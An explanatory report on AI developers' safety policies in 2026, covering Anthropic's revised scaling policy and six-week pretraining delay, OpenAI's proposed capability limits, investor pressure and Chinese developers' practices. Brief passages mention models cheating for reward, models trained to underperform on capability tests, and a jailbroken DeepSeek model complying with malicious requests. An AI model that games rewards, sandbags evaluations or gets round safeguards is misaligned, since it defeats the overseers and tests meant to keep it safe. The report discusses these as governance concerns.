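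Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if rivals did not follow similar rules. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole document and made the commitment less firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

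The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI be able to show that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, but no particular level of protection.

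Anthropic still promises to delay or improve its safeguards in certain situations, which depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
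| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. For example, if a normal year's progress equals the improvement from a ninefold increase in compute, a year at double the pace would equal that from an 81-fold increase.

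None of these commitments applies to a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. A clear lead is unlikely soon, since OpenAI was only three points behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026. The condition that all competitors have strong safeguards fails if even one is careless. This is consistent with the race model, in which the precautions a leader can take depend on the size of its lead.

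Anthropic has made it harder for its managers to use rivals as an excuse. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve its risk reports. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report too. Anthropic must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

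Outside experts disagreed about whether the revision was an improvement. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz approves of a description of the change as Anthropic ceasing to pretend that it had red lines at which it would pause alone, but still wants the company to answer for making promises it was bound to break.

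### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Anthropic refused to promise that it would pause alone, but did so nine months later. Employees across the industry had been asking for ways to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

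In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month, according to a later essay by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes them as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

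Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which is how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

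Anthropic also limited its own use of new models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. The aim is to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait voluntarily. Competition probably explains much of the difference, since a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals too. But Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

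Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the delay was real. One asked in the comments whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and now needed its chips for the next stage of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders may be able to check in future, since Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees. The transfer of 100 people to other work is also harder to explain as part of a normal training schedule.

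### What six weeks cost

A six-week delay would shrink a seven-month American lead over China by about a fifth if Anthropic lost the full six weeks and no other American company released an equally good model in the meantime. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The same delay would shrink a lead of that length by between 12% and 23%.

With a six-week delay, Anthropic risks a larger share of its lead over American rivals than the United States risks of its lead over China. Amodei writes that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But if OpenAI or Google overtook Anthropic during the delay, the United States would lose little or none of its lead over China.

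The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, produced a far lower estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's mathematical model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

The two figures differ because the first is the delay to one training run, while the forecast concerns when AI will reach much higher capabilities, which depends on years of research. That research continues during the delay, when Anthropic can still run experiments, prepare data and improve its existing models. The run that starts in January may therefore use better methods than one that started in November.

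Research would lose the forecast two to three days if it ran at 93% to 95% of its normal speed for six weeks and then returned to normal. The group's model is more complicated than this calculation, but a loss of that size seems plausible when a company keeps nearly all its researchers, chips and existing models.

If the forecast is right, the delay is worthwhile for Anthropic because it gives the company six more weeks to prepare for a more powerful model and delays its long-run progress by only a few days. In those six weeks, the 100 transferred employees would do more work than one person could in eleven years. How much safer this makes the next model depends on what they achieve, which a forecast of capabilities can't measure.

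Waiting before using each new model slows research more than a single delay, because the company has to wait again after every major advance. Forecasters have used versions of the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect:

| Measure | Expected delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 42-day delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
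| 14-day wait after each model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |

These are central estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waits continue as AI takes over more of the research. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They note that Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, whereas a 60-day wait gains about four months.

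In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher, comparing the industry to a driver speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, the waits Anthropic offers add up to only 84 days.

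Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does think the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Unlike Trump, Amodei sees the American lead partly as time that companies can spend on safety.

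### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have adequate safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Agreed limits would address the problem in both companies' frameworks, because a company that stops at one doesn't have to worry that its rivals will carry on.

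Under a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, companies would not cross a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to reach a specific milestone. He suggested measuring the limit in perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word fragment after pretraining and equals e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that first solved open mathematical problems, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

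How long companies would have before reaching the limit depends on how fast their models improve. If the limit were set 0.05 below the current loss, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the pace METR calculated for most of 2026, compared with more than two years at the earlier pace. Companies that expected to reach the limit in a few months would have a strong reason to start work on monitoring immediately.

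Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected on 4 December that the companies' scores aren't comparable. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same as 0.76 at Anthropic. An outside body could solve this by running the same secret test on every company's models.

Kaplan's other main objection, that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, is harder to answer. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's example of GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss but very different capability scores. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The fear is reasonable because a model rewarded for results can learn to get them by cheating.

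Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. But the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and it shows that perplexity can't be the only limit. Combining perplexity with capability tests would be better, though companies could train their models to do badly on those tests or might not look hard for hidden abilities.

Neither of OpenAI's two essays names anyone outside the companies to check that they comply. Kaplan's post suggests evaluators who work inside each company. Without checks on compliance, a company that kept to the limit would have to trust rivals with billions of dollars at stake to do the same.

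The proposal has the same weakness regarding China as Anthropic's delay. If only American companies stopped at the limit, Chinese developers would reach it about seven months later at their usual pace. The Americans would then have to lift the limit or let China take the lead. An American agreement could allow months of safety work, but a longer stop would need Chinese companies to join.

### Whether investors add to the pressure

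Investors could push companies to take fewer precautions, since delays postpone revenue. In his September essay, Amodei blamed "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and argues that a company competing for customers and investors' money should not set the pace. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion.

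Anthropic's investors have little formal power to make it move faster. According to the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly. The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so they could block nearly any attempt by investors to overrule them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their own stock and can do so without losing that vote.

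This protects the founders' decisions rather than safety itself, so outside shareholders could not stop the founders from racing ahead either. The structure can also change. The founders lose control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share, and amendments could alter the trust's power.

Investors without votes can still exert pressure. If Anthropic's income didn't cover its computing bills, it would have to sell more shares or borrow. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings about AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), citing The Information. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

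Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of the November delay, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Anthropic's first-day valuation implies that it has about 18 billion shares, so a rise of about $7.30 a share is worth roughly $130 billion. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, or thought that the rules Amodei proposed would favour a company already in the lead. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as the shares had been volatile and had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before.

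Two resignations in the autumn raised wider doubts about how the companies balance safety and speed. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

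David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Its September pause supports the claim that it slows down. The resignations show that some insiders considered the companies' precautions inadequate, but they don't show that investors were responsible. Rivalry with other developers could also lead to inadequate precautions at a company with no outside shareholders.

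Competition can also improve safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices, partly to attract staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, competition for staff gives companies a reason to take precautions that shareholders alone might not ask for.

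### Safety practice at Chinese developers

Chinese developers have published much less about how they would handle dangerous models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic industry alliance's safety commitments, which included testing their models for weaknesses. But when METR compared companies' safety frameworks a year later, it found twelve, none from a Chinese company.

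In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks. It sets "red lines" that models should not cross and covers many of the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese companies can use it, but it doesn't commit them to delaying anything.

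Chinese law requires more testing before release than American law does, although most of that testing concerns what a chatbot may write. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test a public service on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass this test and still be able to help with a serious cyberattack.

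In the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported better results with the extra filters on its own service. But in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's filters don't come with a downloaded copy of the model, so its results with them are weak evidence of how other people can use that copy.

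Independent ratings put Chinese companies near the bottom, together with some American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, graded eight developers on their safety practices. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or D−. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate Chinese developers that deal with regulators in private.

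Releasing a model's weights makes weak safeguards harder to correct. Anthropic can add filters to Claude, suspend a dangerous user or withdraw the model. Moonshot can't do any of this for copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded, and users can retrain those copies to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers of open-weight models therefore need to find the dangers before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 by deliberately training its open-weight gpt-oss model to be dangerous and checking how much harm it could do. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published their hacking tests of K3 after Moonshot had released it, too late to influence that decision.

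Open-weight release could also affect American safeguards. If a Chinese company published a high-risk model without protections, OpenAI could cite its 2025 clause, and the change in risk would be permanent because nobody could recall the model. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors would no longer apply if even one Chinese developer had a highly capable model and no convincing safety case. The American lead reduces this danger for now. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so it alone would not give either company a good reason to lower its standards.

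### Whether scarce capital means less safety work

A shortage of money could explain part of the difference in safety commitments between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic moved at least 100 employees to safety projects, which is about a third of the number DeepSeek employs in total. Careful testing also needs chips that a company could otherwise use for research, and chips are especially scarce in China. A testing budget the size of the UK AI Security Institute's earlier one would equal more than half of what MiniMax spent on research compute.

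xAI and Meta had far more compute than DeepSeek, but all three received roughly the same safety grade. Anthropic had only slightly more compute than Meta but received a much better grade. Management's priorities therefore seem to matter a great deal among rich companies. But all three developers with better grades were rich, so the comparison can't show that a poor company could match them.

Some safety measures, such as writing a framework, publishing test results and giving outside experts a model a few weeks before release, cost very little compared with training the model. Alibaba could afford all three and still got one of the lowest grades. Even these measures can put a company at a disadvantage, though, because a few weeks' delay matters more when it is trying to win users from better-known rivals. Chinese regulators also ask mainly about content, which gives companies less reason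 to work on other dangers.

China has plenty of researchers who could test its AI models more thoroughly. Stanford HAI counts 812 Chinese papers on responsible AI in 2025, about twice the American total of 394, though the category includes privacy and fairness as well as dangerous capabilities. The count doesn't measure the papers' quality or whether companies use the results.
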